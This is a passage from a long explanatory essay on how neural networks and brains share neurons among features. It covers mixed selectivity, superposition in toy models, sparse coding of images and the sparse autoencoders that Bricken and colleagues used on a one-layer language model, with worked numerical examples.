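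Similar evidence comes from mice that had to combine two cues by an XOR rule to know which way to turn. According to *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, cells in the retrosplenial cortex carried 86% less information per cell about the XOR answer on error trials than on correct ones. This experiment comes closer to the theory than the monkey experiment does, because a linear readout of specialized neurons can't solve the mice's task. However, some recordings from the prefrontal cortex have found no nonlinear mixing.

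Artificial networks can develop mixed units too. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* reports that 21.6% of the units in a trained recurrent network (one that feeds its activity back into itself) responded to both the current rule and the stimulus. But the study counted any unit that responded to more than one variable, so the figure includes units that mix variables linearly, and linear mixing does not help with a task like XOR.

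### What mixing costs

If high dimensionality were always good, the best code would have a separate neuron for every combination. In the tone-and-light task, that means four neurons, one for each row of the table. A linear readout could sort the rows in any way. But an animal that had learned to respond to the tone alone would have learned nothing about the tone with the light, because the two situations would have no active neuron in common. With neurons a and b, whatever it learned about a would carry over. (The 2013 team checked whether cells of this one-condition kind explained their result, and found that the monkeys' activity was too dense for that.)

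Noise makes the problem worse. Fusi and colleagues describe a listener who must tell which of two sounds is louder, using one neuron for each ear. With only a few examples, a readout that uses both firing rates may fit the noise in those examples and draw its dividing line in the wrong place. Reducing the two rates to their difference removes the irrelevant dimension, so the same few examples are enough. In their view, the brain needs to discard dimensions that don't matter for the task and then expand the ones that do.

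The prefrontal cortex may do both in succession. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* describes monkeys that judged whether two numbers were the same. The population included specialized and mixed neurons. It first represented the numbers together with details such as their order, then represented the decision in a low-dimensional form that did not depend on which numbers the monkey had seen. The readout of "same" or "different" also worked for pairs of numbers it had not been trained on.

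Mixing can also make it harder to recover the original variables. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a review by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), discusses a 2015 analysis by Orhan and Ma of neurons that average their responses to two stimuli. In that model, a decoder recovered each stimulus less accurately when neurons mixed their responses than when every neuron's response was halved in strength. Orhan and Ma suggested that mixing suits tasks that need some function of the stimuli rather than the stimuli themselves.

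### Five features in two dimensions

Superposition addresses the opposite situation, in which there are more features than neurons and later layers need the features individually. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied it in a network small enough to draw. The input x is a list of feature values. Each value is zero with a fixed probability, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into fewer numbers and then tries to restore it:

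h = Wx

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a table of weights whose columns are the directions of the features in the compressed space. Wᵀ is the same table with rows and columns exchanged, so WᵀW lists how much every direction overlaps with every other. The bias b shifts each result, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training minimizes the squared difference between input and output, counting errors more heavily for features the researchers designated as important.

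The network had five features to represent and only two dimensions. When the features were usually present, it represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never represented more features than it had dimensions, however sparse the features were.

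An even smaller example shows why sparsity matters. Suppose a network has one neuron for two features, each either on or off. The neuron could represent one feature and ignore the other, or it could output +1 for one and −1 for the other. The shared readout fails only when both features are on and cancel out. If each feature is independently on 10% of the time, both are on 1% of the time. Missing both gives a squared error of 2, so the average error from sharing is 0.02. Ignoring one feature gives an average error of 0.09, even if the network makes the best constant guess for it. If each feature is on half the time, sharing is worse, with an average error of 0.5 compared with 0.25 for ignoring one.

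The pentagon works in a similar way. Let five directions of length 1, A to E, be 72 degrees apart. The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, so neighbours overlap by 0.31 and the others by −0.81. A bias of −0.31 is just enough to cancel the overlap between neighbours. With a value of 1 for each active feature, the outputs are:

| Active features | A | B | C | D | E |
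|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only A is active, its output is 1 − 0.31 = 0.69. Its neighbours' outputs are 0.31 − 0.31 = 0, and the ReLU sets the other two, which are negative, to 0. The network recovers the right feature, somewhat weakened, with no false signals. When two neighbours are active together, each increases the other's output.

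When A and C are active, the input to the ReLU for each is 1 − 0.81 − 0.31 = −0.12, so the ReLU sets both to zero. B, which lies between them, receives 0.31 from each, so its output after the bias is 0.31 even though B is absent. Elhage and colleagues call this interference.

Such errors are tolerable if they are rare enough. If each feature is present 10% of the time, exactly one feature is active nine times as often as exactly two non-neighbours. If each is present half the time, the two cases are equally common, and the pentagon is a poor code.

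Each of the two compressed numbers is polysemantic. With A along the horizontal axis, every feature affects the horizontal number, which is 1 for A, 0.31 for B and E, and −0.81 for C and D.

Interference would be smaller in a real layer than it is in two dimensions. In a space with m dimensions, the typical overlap between random directions is about 1/√m, or roughly 0.03 for a thousand dimensions. The number of directions that can fit with only small overlaps grows exponentially with m. A wide layer could therefore represent far more features than it has neurons, as long as few features were active together.

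### When can the features be recovered?

The directions A and C add up to an arrow of length 0.62 that points exactly along B. A and C at full strength therefore produce the same two numbers as B alone at a strength of 0.62, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart.

The theory of compressed sensing gives conditions under which this can be avoided. It deals with recovering a long list of numbers from a shorter list of measurements, each a weighted sum of the originals. In general this is impossible, because many long lists produce the same measurements. It becomes possible if most of the numbers in the long list are zero and no two such sparse lists produce the same measurements.

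Suppose at most k features are active at a time. If two different inputs gave the same measurements, the difference between them would involve at most 2k features and would give measurements of zero. Recovery is therefore possible in principle if no set of 2k directions contains a combination that cancels out. The pentagon meets this condition for one active feature, because any two of its directions are independent, but not for two, because any three directions in a plane have a combination that cancels out.

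A layer's features may be recoverable even when a simple decoder cannot recover them. A linear readout takes little compute, but to recover every combination of k active features, it needs a layer whose width grows almost with the square of k. A decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of the activity needs a width that grows only in proportion to k, apart from a logarithmic factor. According to Shi and colleagues, many apparently conflicting claims about how much a layer can represent come from assuming different decoders. A feature may therefore be present even when a linear probe, a linear readout trained to detect it, fails to do so. In the example of two features on one neuron, a linear readout never explains more than half of a feature's variation, while a readout with a ReLU becomes nearly perfect as the features become rarer.

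All this assumes that whoever decodes the activity knows the directions. Nobody knows them for a trained language model, so researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to find both the directions and the values.

### More dimensions or fewer

Mixed selectivity uses extra neurons to make combinations easy to read, as in the XOR example, where two variables take up three dimensions. Superposition saves neurons at the risk of confusing one feature with another, as in the pentagon, where five features share two dimensions. Nonlinear mixing is useful even when neurons are plentiful, whereas networks use superposition when they have too few neurons to give each feature its own.

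The toy model also mixes features differently. Its compressed numbers are weighted sums of features, which is the linear mixing that Fusi and colleagues say adds no dimensions. Representing the tone and the light by overlapping directions would not help a linear readout solve XOR.

We can't reliably tell the two apart in a single neuron by comparing its response to a pair of features with the sum of its responses to each. Neurons in an MLP layer pass a weighted sum through a nonlinear function, so for most of them the responses would not add up exactly, whatever the reason for the mixing. The answer also depends on what we count as a feature. The neuron for ab mixes two variables if the features are "tone" and "light", but it is monosemantic if "tone and light together" is itself a feature.

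Both ideas apply when a network computes with features that share neurons. Hänni and colleagues proved in 2024 that a single layer can make every pairwise combination of many sparse features readable with relatively few neurons. Some layers with random weights can do this without training. Similarly, Fusi and colleagues argue that random connections in brains are a very efficient source of mixed selectivity. Because a combination such as "in French and about politics" can be readable without training, a successful probe for it is weak evidence that the model learned or uses it.

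### Mixing without superposition

The toy model shows how superposition can produce polysemantic neurons, but these neurons can also arise without it. Under the definition Shi and colleagues adopt, superposition requires that the features' directions overlap and that a single decoder can recover each feature to a stated accuracy. Several other causes of polysemantic neurons fail one of these conditions.

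The simplest reason is that the feature directions may be rotated relative to the neurons' axes. If two neurons each represent one feature and both feature directions are turned by 45 degrees, the first feature now sets both neurons to 0.71, and the second sets one to −0.71 and the other to 0.71. Each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere with each other. Turning the axes back restores the original code. Such rotations matter most in places like the residual stream, whose axes have no special status.

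Features can also end up sharing a neuron by chance. Lecomte and colleagues (2024, reviewed by Shi and colleagues) studied networks with enough neurons to give every feature its own. Even then, random starting weights can leave one neuron best placed to pick up several features, and noise or a training term that encourages sparse activity can keep those features together. They called this incidental polysemanticity. If it is common, making a model wider will not by itself produce neurons that each represent a single feature.

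The way language models are trained can also favour mixing. Bricken and colleagues (2023) illustrated this with a single neuron that can only be on or off. Suppose there are four equally likely situations, each followed by a different word. The model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave the correct word.

If the neuron is on for only one situation, the model predicts the word with certainty a quarter of the time, with a loss of zero. The rest of the time it has to divide its prediction among three words, with a loss of ln 3, so the average loss is ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron is instead on for two of the situations, the model always has to divide its prediction between two words, and the loss is lower, at ln 2 ≈ 0.69. This isn't superposition in Shi and colleagues' sense, because no decoder could tell which of the two situations had turned the neuron on. Preventing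 superposition would therefore not be enough to make neurons monosemantic.

Finally, some neurons may be less mixed than they look, as Cammarata argues about the cat-car neuron. A neuron can also be more mixed than it looks. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which the top examples for random directions formed coherent patterns about as often as those for trained neurons. A coherent set of top examples is therefore weak evidence that a neuron has one meaning, both in the early single-neuron studies and in any new ones that rely on such examples.

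### When should a neuron have one meaning?

Because mixed neurons can arise in so many ways, neurons that represent a single feature also need explaining. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, ask when training would produce them. This is a question of identifiability, meaning whether the best solution to a task must recover the variables behind the data or could mix them and do equally well.

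They imagine data produced by a set of hidden variables, such as how furry or how round an object is, and a network that learns to classify the data. They prove that if the network has at least as many neurons as there are variables that matter for the classification, every best solution represents those variables linearly, apart from activity that doesn't affect the answer. They also prove that with fewer neurons, the best solution generally distorts the variables nonlinearly.

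Each neuron in a linear representation can still mix all the variables, as in the rotated code. Zhou and Klindt need more assumptions to get one variable per neuron. They assume that the hidden variables are never negative and usually small, and that each class of data has its own typical values for them. They also assume that the network has exactly as many neurons as variables, and that the neurons' outputs are never negative and have a fixed variance within each class. Among the solutions that classify best, they choose the one with the lowest energy, meaning the smallest average squared activity. They prove that in this solution each neuron represents exactly one variable.

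Mixing features by addition uses more energy, measured here as average squared activity. Take two independent variables, each with an exponential distribution (many small values and a few large ones), a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. A neuron that represents one of them has an average squared activity of 2, the variance plus the square of the mean. A neuron that outputs their sum divided by √2 has the same variance but a mean of 1.41, so its average squared activity is 1 + 2 = 3. Mixing by subtraction would keep the mean low, but some outputs would be negative, which violates the assumptions.

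In simulations with ten random starts, networks with non-negative outputs and data of this kind slowly converged on one variable per neuron. Networks that allowed negative outputs kept mixing variables within neurons, as did networks trained on a different kind of data from earlier theories. The result held under moderate violations of some assumptions, but the separation was much worse when the hidden variables themselves could be negative.

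Zhou and Klindt see this as a possible explanation of cells like those that responded to Jennifer Aniston. But it requires equal numbers of neurons and variables, which is very restrictive. Nobody knows how many variables underlie photographs or text, and there is no reason to expect the number to match the width of a layer.

Another theorem covers data with many sparse variables, where the labels depend only on a smaller number of combinations of those variables. The network learns the combinations, and a sparse decoder can in principle recover all the original variables, under the same condition on cancelling directions as in compressed sensing. In practice, recovering the variables was harder when the directions were unknown. The correlation between the true and recovered variables was about 0.86 when one variable was active at a time and fell noticeably as more became active.

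In real networks, Zhou and Klindt could test only an indirect prediction, that cleaner neurons should be more likely to have a counterpart in another network. This held for all twelve comparisons among four image models, and more weakly for language models. The correlations in two macaques were 0.16 and 0.14, neither statistically significant. Goodfire supported the work with a grant, and the researchers used the company's interpretability agent.

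### Evidence from trained models

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small networks with artificial features, but said it was very unclear how far their results would generalize to real networks. Four years later, the evidence from real models is still mostly indirect. Researchers would need to know a model's features to apply the definition of superposition directly, and they are still trying to find those features. Shi and colleagues conclude that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from superposition and how much from the other causes.

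Some indirect evidence comes from how loss changes with layer width. In toy models with strong superposition, Liu and colleagues (2025) predicted that loss should fall in inverse proportion to width, because features overlap less in wider layers. In open language models, they found that the exponent for this decline was 0.91, close to the predicted 1. But they treated each token as a feature and examined only the final part of the model, which turns its internal activity into predictions of words. The close match makes interference between overlapping features a plausible explanation of the trend but does not prove it.

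Superposition might also help explain adversarial examples, inputs with tiny changes that cause a network to make a mistake. A tiny change could nudge many overlapping directions at once, and the interference could add up. In Elhage and colleagues' toy model, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found that when they gave a small network as many dimensions as it had classes, the overlaps disappeared and all 1,000 attacks failed. For deeper image models, they found only correlations between the pattern of successful attacks and the pattern of interference.

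Whether a network mixes features can depend on how training scores its errors, even when the task and the number of neurons stay the same. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to compute 100 simple functions, and it did better than a network that computed 50 of them perfectly and ignored the rest. This looked like computation in superposition, but Bhagat and colleagues (2026) showed that the task's design had unintentionally mixed the inputs into the target outputs, and that the advantage vanished without this mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) repeated the task without the mixing and found that a network trained on squared error computed half of the functions and dropped the others. When they instead raised the errors to the fourth power, which penalizes large errors more heavily, the network did share its neurons. Each function used five to seven neurons,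 and each neuron contributed to ten to twelve functions.

The most direct support for the scarcity explanation comes from changing the number of neurons. Kong and colleagues (2026) split neurons into smaller ones with fewer connections each, keeping the total number of nonzero weights the same. On simple logical tasks, the neurons became less polysemantic and accuracy improved, most of all where neurons had responded to the most things. This result is difficult to explain by rotation alone. It is also hard to reconcile with Cammarata's report of a redesigned InceptionV1 whose last layer became readable without getting larger. The two findings could both be true if scarcity matters in some networks and poor design in others.

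Elhage and colleagues predicted that mixture-of-experts models would have less superposition than dense models, and testing this could help to settle the matter. In a dense model, each extra neuron requires arithmetic even when it is silent. Mixture-of-experts models avoid most of that arithmetic, so they can give rare features neurons of their own with less computation. Shi and colleagues found no direct test of the prediction, although several leading open models now use the mixture-of-experts design.

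## How did a theory of the visual cortex become a way to read language models?

To read features that share neurons, researchers have to find each feature's direction and how strongly it is present in a given activation vector. Neuroscientists worked on a problem of the same form in the 1990s, when they wanted to explain why cells in the visual cortex respond to edges.

### Efficient coding

In 1961, a decade before his single-neuron doctrine, Horace Barlow proposed that the early stages of the senses recode their input to make it less redundant. Neighbouring points in a natural scene usually have similar brightness, so cells that each signalled the brightness of one point would mostly repeat one another. In an efficient code, each cell's activity is as independent as possible of the other cells' activity.

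Entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable a signal is, makes this idea precise. The entropies of the individual cells add up to at least the entropy of the whole population, and the two are equal only if the cells are independent. If the code must preserve the information in the image, the population's entropy can't change, so lowering the entropy of individual cells brings them closer to independence. One way to do this is to keep each cell silent most of the time. An on-off cell that is on half the time has an entropy of 1 bit, while one that is on 1% of the time has 0.08 bits.

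### Sparse coding

In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, turned this reasoning into an algorithm that learns from photographs. They described each small patch of a photograph as a weighted sum of patterns:

patch ≈ a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + a₃φ₃ + …

A patch of 16 by 16 pixels is a list of 256 numbers, so each pattern φ is a direction in a 256-dimensional space. The patterns are the same for every patch, but their strengths, the coefficients a, vary. In the theory, each coefficient is the activity of a cell in the visual cortex.

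The algorithm looks for patterns and coefficients that minimize

cost = squared error + λ[S(a₁/σ) + S(a₂/σ) + …]

The squared error, added up over the pixels, measures how badly the weighted sum reproduces the patch. The rest of the expression penalizes activity. The constant λ sets how much sparseness counts relative to accuracy, σ sets the scale, and the function S gives a smaller penalty when activity is concentrated in a few coefficients than when it is spread out. Olshausen and Field tried log(1 + x²), the absolute value |x| and −exp(−x²) for S, with similar results. For example, coefficients of 1 and 0 have the same sum of squares as coefficients of 0.71 and 0.71. With the absolute value, S adds up to 1 for the concentrated pair and 1.41 for the spread-out pair. With the logarithm, the totals are 0.69 and 0.81.

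The algorithm alternates between inference and learning. During inference, the patterns stay fixed and the coefficients for one patch change until they settle:

change in aᵢ = bᵢ − Σⱼ Cᵢⱼaⱼ − (λ/σ)S′(aᵢ/σ)

bᵢ measures how well pattern i matches the patch, Cᵢⱼ is the overlap between patterns i and j, and S′ is the slope of S. A good match raises a pattern's coefficient, while overlap with other active patterns and the penalty on activity lower it. Patterns that could account for the same part of the patch therefore compete, and most of their coefficients end up near zero.

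During learning, the coefficients stay fixed and each pattern shifts slightly:

change in φᵢ = η × average of aᵢ(patch − reconstruction)

The constant η is a small step size. Each update moves a pattern towards what the current reconstruction leaves out, giving the most weight to the patches on which that pattern was most active. Olshausen and Field updated the patterns after every 100 patches. They also kept adjusting the length of each pattern, because otherwise the algorithm could reduce the penalty by making patterns longer and coefficients smaller, without making the code sparser.

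They trained 192 patterns on patches from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. The algorithm had no built-in information about cells or edges, but after about 400,000 patches, most of the patterns had become short stripes of light and dark, each with its own position, angle and width. Simple cells, which Hubel and Wiesel had studied in the primary visual cortex (V1), respond to the same kind of stimulus.

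An older method, principal components analysis, does not produce such patterns. It finds the directions, at right angles to each other, along which the data vary most. On photographs, these are patterns that spread across the whole patch. The method uses only correlations between pairs of pixels, whereas an edge is a regularity among many pixels. If photographs are scrambled into noise with the same pairwise correlations but no edges, the method gives components that look identical.

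Olshausen and Field also tested the algorithm on artificial images built from a few known components, and it recovered the components even when they overlapped. This test is important for later work because nobody has a list of the correct components for photographs or language models.

### How well does the theory fit the cortex?

The learned patterns were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, while the stimuli that real simple cells respond to are about twice as long as they are wide. Martin Rehn and Friedrich Sommer later matched the variety of shapes in V1 better with a version that limits the number of active cells rather than their total activity.

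The 1996 code had fewer patterns than pixels, although the algorithm also works with overcomplete sets, which have more patterns than pixels. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) studied the overcomplete case, which is closer to the anatomy because V1 has at least 200 times as many neurons as inputs from the thalamus. The patterns in an overcomplete set have to overlap, and the code uses only those needed for a given image. A cell's response therefore depends on which competing cells are active, and isn't simply a weighted sum of the pixels. This could explain why real simple cells depart slightly from linear behaviour.

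Researchers long had to infer how many V1 cells are active at once from single-cell recordings. In *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) measured this directly in two awake macaques. They used a protein that glows when a cell is active to watch 1,225 cells in one monkey and 982 in the other while the animals viewed 2,250 natural images. On average, an image drove about six cells (0.49%) in the first monkey and four (0.42%) in the second above half of their own peak response.

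These figures describe only the strong responses. A decoder that used all the cells identified the image correctly 54% of the time for one monkey and 38% for the other, compared with 0.04% for guessing. The strongest 0.5% of responses gave about half of that accuracy, but the decoder needed the strongest 40% in one monkey and 30% in the other to reach 99% of the full accuracy. So the weaker responses also carry information, and whether V1 is "super-sparse" depends on whether the cells that receive its output can use these weaker responses.

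Tang and colleagues also report that the average cell responded strongly to about 0.5% of the images, and they take this as a sign that selective cells and sparse populations go together. But this average must equal the average share of cells that responded strongly to an image, because both are the number of cell-image pairs with a strong response divided by the total number of pairs.

Sparse activity in the cortex does not prove that its code is optimized for sparseness. Firing uses a lot of energy, and one estimate based on that energy use is that fewer than 1% of the neurons in a brain area can be substantially active at once. The cortex might therefore be sparse to save energy, whatever the statistics of natural images. Pietro Berkes, Ben White and József Fiser raised a more direct objection in 2009. If the visual cortex learned to make its code sparser, its activity should become sparser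 with visual experience, but they found that activity in young ferrets became less sparse.

The edge-like patterns are also weaker evidence than they first appear. Olshausen and Field acknowledged that several other algorithms with related aims might produce them. They left open how to explain cells that respond to motion in one direction and the strongly nonlinear cells at later stages of vision. I think the theory is a good account of why simple cells have the shapes they do, but no one has established that the cortex works on this principle.

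### From word vectors to transformers

Sparse coding can be useful elsewhere even if it isn't true of the brain, because the algorithm works on any lists of numbers that might be sums of a few recurring directions.

In 2016, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues applied sparse coding to word vectors, which are lists of a few hundred numbers that a program learns for each word from the words that appear near it. A word such as "tie" has only one vector for all its meanings. The team argued that this vector is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors that the separate meanings would have had, and used sparse coding to split it up. They learned about 2,000 directions and represented each word's vector as a combination of at most five of them.

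In 2021 Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen, Bruno Olshausen and Yann LeCun applied sparse coding to the vectors inside a transformer, where the vector for a word depends on its context. Olshausen was one of the inventors of sparse coding. Some of the directions the team found matched a particular meaning of a word, and others matched patterns that ran through a whole sentence.

Elhage and colleagues' work on superposition gave a reason to expect such directions in language models, and researchers outside the large companies quickly followed it up. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge showed in late 2022 that a sparse autoencoder could recover known features from artificial data. In 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, including Sharkey, applied the method to small open language models. They had a language model explain the features, as in the GPT-2 XL study, and the features scored better than single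 neurons.

A team at Anthropic came to the same method after trying others. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) explains that the team first hoped to train language models without superposition, and went as far as allowing only one neuron in a layer to be active at a time. This removed the superposition, but the neurons still had several meanings, and their example with four words illustrates why. Standard dictionary learning on an ordinary model overfitted, so they turned to sparse autoencoders.

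*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) says that sparse autoencoders build directly on decades of work in sparse coding and dictionary learning. The mathematics carried over almost unchanged, but it describes different things in the two fields. In the theory of the visual cortex, the data is an image and the sparse coefficients are the activity of neurons. Interpretability researchers instead treat the activity of neurons as the data, and the coefficients belong to the autoencoder, which is outside the network being studied. If the superposition hypothesis is right, these coefficients correspond to the neurons of an imaginary, much larger and sparser network that the real one approximates.

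### The sparse autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. The SAE that Bricken and colleagues used has two layers, an encoder and a decoder. For an activation vector x, in slightly simplified notation:

f = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)

x̂ = Df + c

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The encoder first subtracts a fixed vector c, which serves as a typical activation vector, so the features only have to account for differences from it. It then computes one weighted sum per feature, using weights from the table E, and adds a bias from b. A negative bias acts as a threshold that the weighted sum has to exceed for the feature to be active. The outputs of the ReLU, f, are the strengths of the features.

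The decoder multiplies each feature's strength by that feature's direction, a column of the table D, then sums the results and adds c back. This is the weighted sum of patterns from sparse coding, with the columns of D as the patterns φ and the strengths f as the weights a. Unlike the weights a, the strengths f can't be negative, so two opposite properties need separate directions.

The first part of the loss, the squared reconstruction error, keeps the SAE's output close to the activations. The second is an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute strengths. Without it, the SAE could reproduce x by using many features weakly, which would be no easier to interpret than the neurons. Raising λ gives fewer active features but a worse reconstruction. Each direction has a fixed length of 1, for much the same reason that Olshausen and Field controlled the lengths of their patterns.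 If the lengths could vary, the SAE could double every direction and halve every strength, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

Training the SAE with squared error also avoids the incentive to mix meanings that comes with predicting words. With that incentive, the SAE's own features might become mixed, and the researchers would have to untangle those too.

During training, some features stop activating on any input. Bricken and colleagues periodically looked for these "dead" features and reset their encoder weights to match activation vectors that the SAE was reproducing badly. They also found that more data made features easier to interpret, and eventually used 8 billion activation vectors, about 20,000 times as many examples as Olshausen and Field used.

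The training loss gives little evidence about whether the features are the right ones. Olshausen and Field could compare their patterns with cells that physiologists had measured. Bricken and colleagues looked for an easily measured indicator of whether an SAE was working, but did not find a satisfactory one.

### One pass or many

In sparse coding, the coefficients for each input influence one another until they settle. An SAE instead computes each feature's coefficient once, without using the coefficients of the other features.

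A small example shows what this changes. Let the dictionary contain three directions in a plane, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and let the input be (1, 1). The first two directions reproduce the input exactly with a strength of 1 each, for an L1 penalty of 2. The third direction does it alone with a strength of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41, so sparse coding chooses the third. A one-pass encoder that uses the same three directions as its weights, with no biases, switches on all three:

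| Direction | Strength with the lowest penalty | Strength from one pass |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |

The one-pass reconstruction is twice as large as it should be, because the encoder has counted the same activity twice.

In the iterative version, the third direction suppresses the others. Suppose the penalty on activity lowers each active coefficient by 0.1. The third direction settles at a strength of 1.41 − 0.1 = 1.31. Its overlap with the first is 0.71, so it reduces the drive on the first from 1 to 1 − 0.71 × 1.31 = 0.07. That is less than the penalty of 0.1, so the first direction stays off, and so does the second.

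Training helps the one-pass encoder somewhat, because its weights don't have to match the decoder's directions. With weights (1, −1), for example, the first feature is active only when the first number exceeds the second, so it is inactive for the input (1, 1). The third feature is harder because, for inputs that are never negative, its correct strength is 1.41 times the smaller of the two numbers, and no weighted sum followed by a ReLU can compute that for every such input. With both weights at 1.41 and a bias of −1.41, the feature's strength is right for (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), but for (2, 2) it is 4.24 instead of 2.83.

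The description with the smallest L1 penalty may be wrong. If the first direction stands for French, the second for politics and the third for French politics, the input (1, 1) might come from a text with the first two features or from a text with the third. The activation vector is the same in both cases, so minimizing the L1 penalty selects the description with the smaller total of absolute coefficients. Better inference finds that description more reliably, but can't show that the network uses it.

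Bricken and colleagues chose SAEs partly because they are a weak form of dictionary learning. SAEs can handle billions of examples, which is difficult with iterative methods. The team also worried that iterative methods might be too strong and recover features from the activations that the language model itself cannot access. Recovering a sparse code exactly is a very hard computational problem, and a language model isn't solving it at every layer. An SAE's encoder is built much like an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the model at extracting features.

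This argument makes sense for a single layer, because a neuron in the next layer also gets only one pass. But several layers in a row could carry out several steps of inference, so a feature that one pass misses might still be available to the model a few layers later.

Charles O'Neill and colleagues proved in 2024 that a one-pass encoder of this kind can fail to find the best sparse code even when finding it is possible. More powerful encoders recovered the codes better with modestly more computation. They also produced more interpretable features on language models, which is some evidence against the concern that stronger methods would find meaningless ones. This evidence isn't conclusive, because people may find a feature easy to interpret even if the model doesn't use it.

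Valérie Costa and colleagues brought iteration back in 2025 with an SAE based on matching pursuit, an older method from signal processing. The encoder picks the direction that best matches the input, subtracts that direction's contribution, and repeats this on what remains. For the input (1, 1), it picks the third direction and stops, because nothing remains after the subtraction.

The method is greedy, so it can still go wrong. For the input (2, 1), the third direction matches slightly better than the first (2.12 compared with 2). Subtracting it leaves (0.5, −0.5), and no positive amounts of the three directions can remove that remainder. Yet the input has an exact description, with a coefficient of 1.41 for the third direction and 1 for the first. Inference in sparse coding can find this description because it can lower coefficients that start too high.

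### Bricken's route from neuroscience

Trenton Bricken's career followed much the same path as the idea. His Harvard supervisor was Gabriel Kreiman, who had worked on the study that found the Jennifer Aniston cell, and Bricken also co-authored work with Olshausen. His thesis, *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (2025), presents the SAE work as the last of four projects on sparseness in brains and machines.

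The first project concerned sparse distributed memory, Pentti Kanerva's 1988 model of how a brain could retrieve a memory from an imperfect cue. Each neuron in the model has an address, a long list of zeros and ones, and the memory is called sparse because neurons occupy only a tiny share of the possible addresses. The model stores a memory in every neuron whose address is close enough to the memory's own, and recalls by averaging what it finds in all the neurons close to the cue. Memories near the cue count for more, because more of the neurons around the cue hold them, and their weight falls off roughly exponentially with distance. Attention layers in transformers also weight tokens by an exponential function of similarity. Bricken and Cengiz Pehlevan showed in 2021 that the two operations are nearly the same if all vectors have the same length and the exponential has the right steepness.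 In trained translation models whose vectors do have the same length, the learned steepness fell within the range that would suit Kanerva's model. This isn't strong evidence that brains and transformers work alike, even though Kanerva's model fits the wiring of the cerebellum fairly well. The comparison relies on several approximations, and other researchers had already derived attention from a different model of memory, the Hopfield network.

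Another project bears more directly on sparse coding. Bricken, Olshausen, Kreiman and Rylan Schaeffer trained a network to remove random noise they had added to images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The network had one hidden layer of 10,000 ReLU neurons, and its training did not penalise neuron activity. When the noise was strong enough, many neurons developed edge-like filters similar to those of simple cells, and others developed spot-like filters similar to those of cells in the retina. In networks trained on compressed versions of the same photographs, the share of active neurons fell as the noise increased.

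Noise has this effect because a silent ReLU neuron blocks it. Suppose noise typically moves a neuron's weighted sum up or down by 1. If the sum would otherwise be −3, noise lifts it above zero only about 0.1% of the time, so the output is nearly always exactly zero. If the sum would otherwise be 3, almost all the noise passes through to the output. The network therefore does best when each neuron is usually well below its threshold and goes well above it for the few things it detects. Consistent with this, the neurons learned negative biases, and networks whose activation functions have no flat region at zero, such as tanh, did not become sparse.

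The effect also appeared in small language models. Without noise, 17%, 18% and 30% of the neurons in the three MLP layers were active. After training with fairly strong noise, the shares were 6%, 2% and 13%. The layers stayed sparse when the researchers removed the noise, and the models performed about as well as before. But the accuracy of AlexNet, an older image classifier, ended up about 20 percentage points lower on new images, and its apparent sparseness came from dead neurons, which no longer activate for any input.

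Bricken suggests that brain activity may be sparse mainly because brains have to cope with noise, with energy savings as an added benefit. The experiment shows that noise is enough to produce sparse activity in some artificial networks, but not that it did so in the cortex. The comparison with real cells was also only by eye. But the network learned edge-like filters without any penalty on activity, so finding such filters in V1 does not by itself show that the cortex minimizes such a penalty.

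## What did Bricken and colleagues find in a small language model?

Bricken and colleagues had no list of correct features to check their sparse autoencoder against, so they tested its features much as a physiologist tests cells. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, points out in its summary for general readers, *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, that researchers could record and stimulate every neuron in a network but still could not interpret single neurons. One neuron in the model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, the requests that browsers send to websites, and Korean text.

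### The model and the dictionaries

Bricken and colleagues studied a very small model, a transformer with one attention layer followed by one MLP layer of 512 ReLU neurons. They trained it on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. They trained a second network on the same text, with different random starting weights.

Because the model has only one layer, the researchers can read a feature's effects on the model's output from the weights. After the MLP layer, the only remaining step turns the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and that step is nearly linear. An active feature therefore raises the scores of some tokens and lowers those of others, roughly in proportion to its strength. The researchers can then compare these effects with what activates the feature.

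The team trained SAEs on the 8 billion activation vectors, with 512 to 131,072 features each, or one to 256 per neuron. Most of the analysis concerns one SAE with 4,096 features. Of these, 168 were dead (never active across 100 million tokens), and another 292 were active on fewer than one token in a million. The team excluded both groups, which left 3,636 features.

### Testing a feature like a cell

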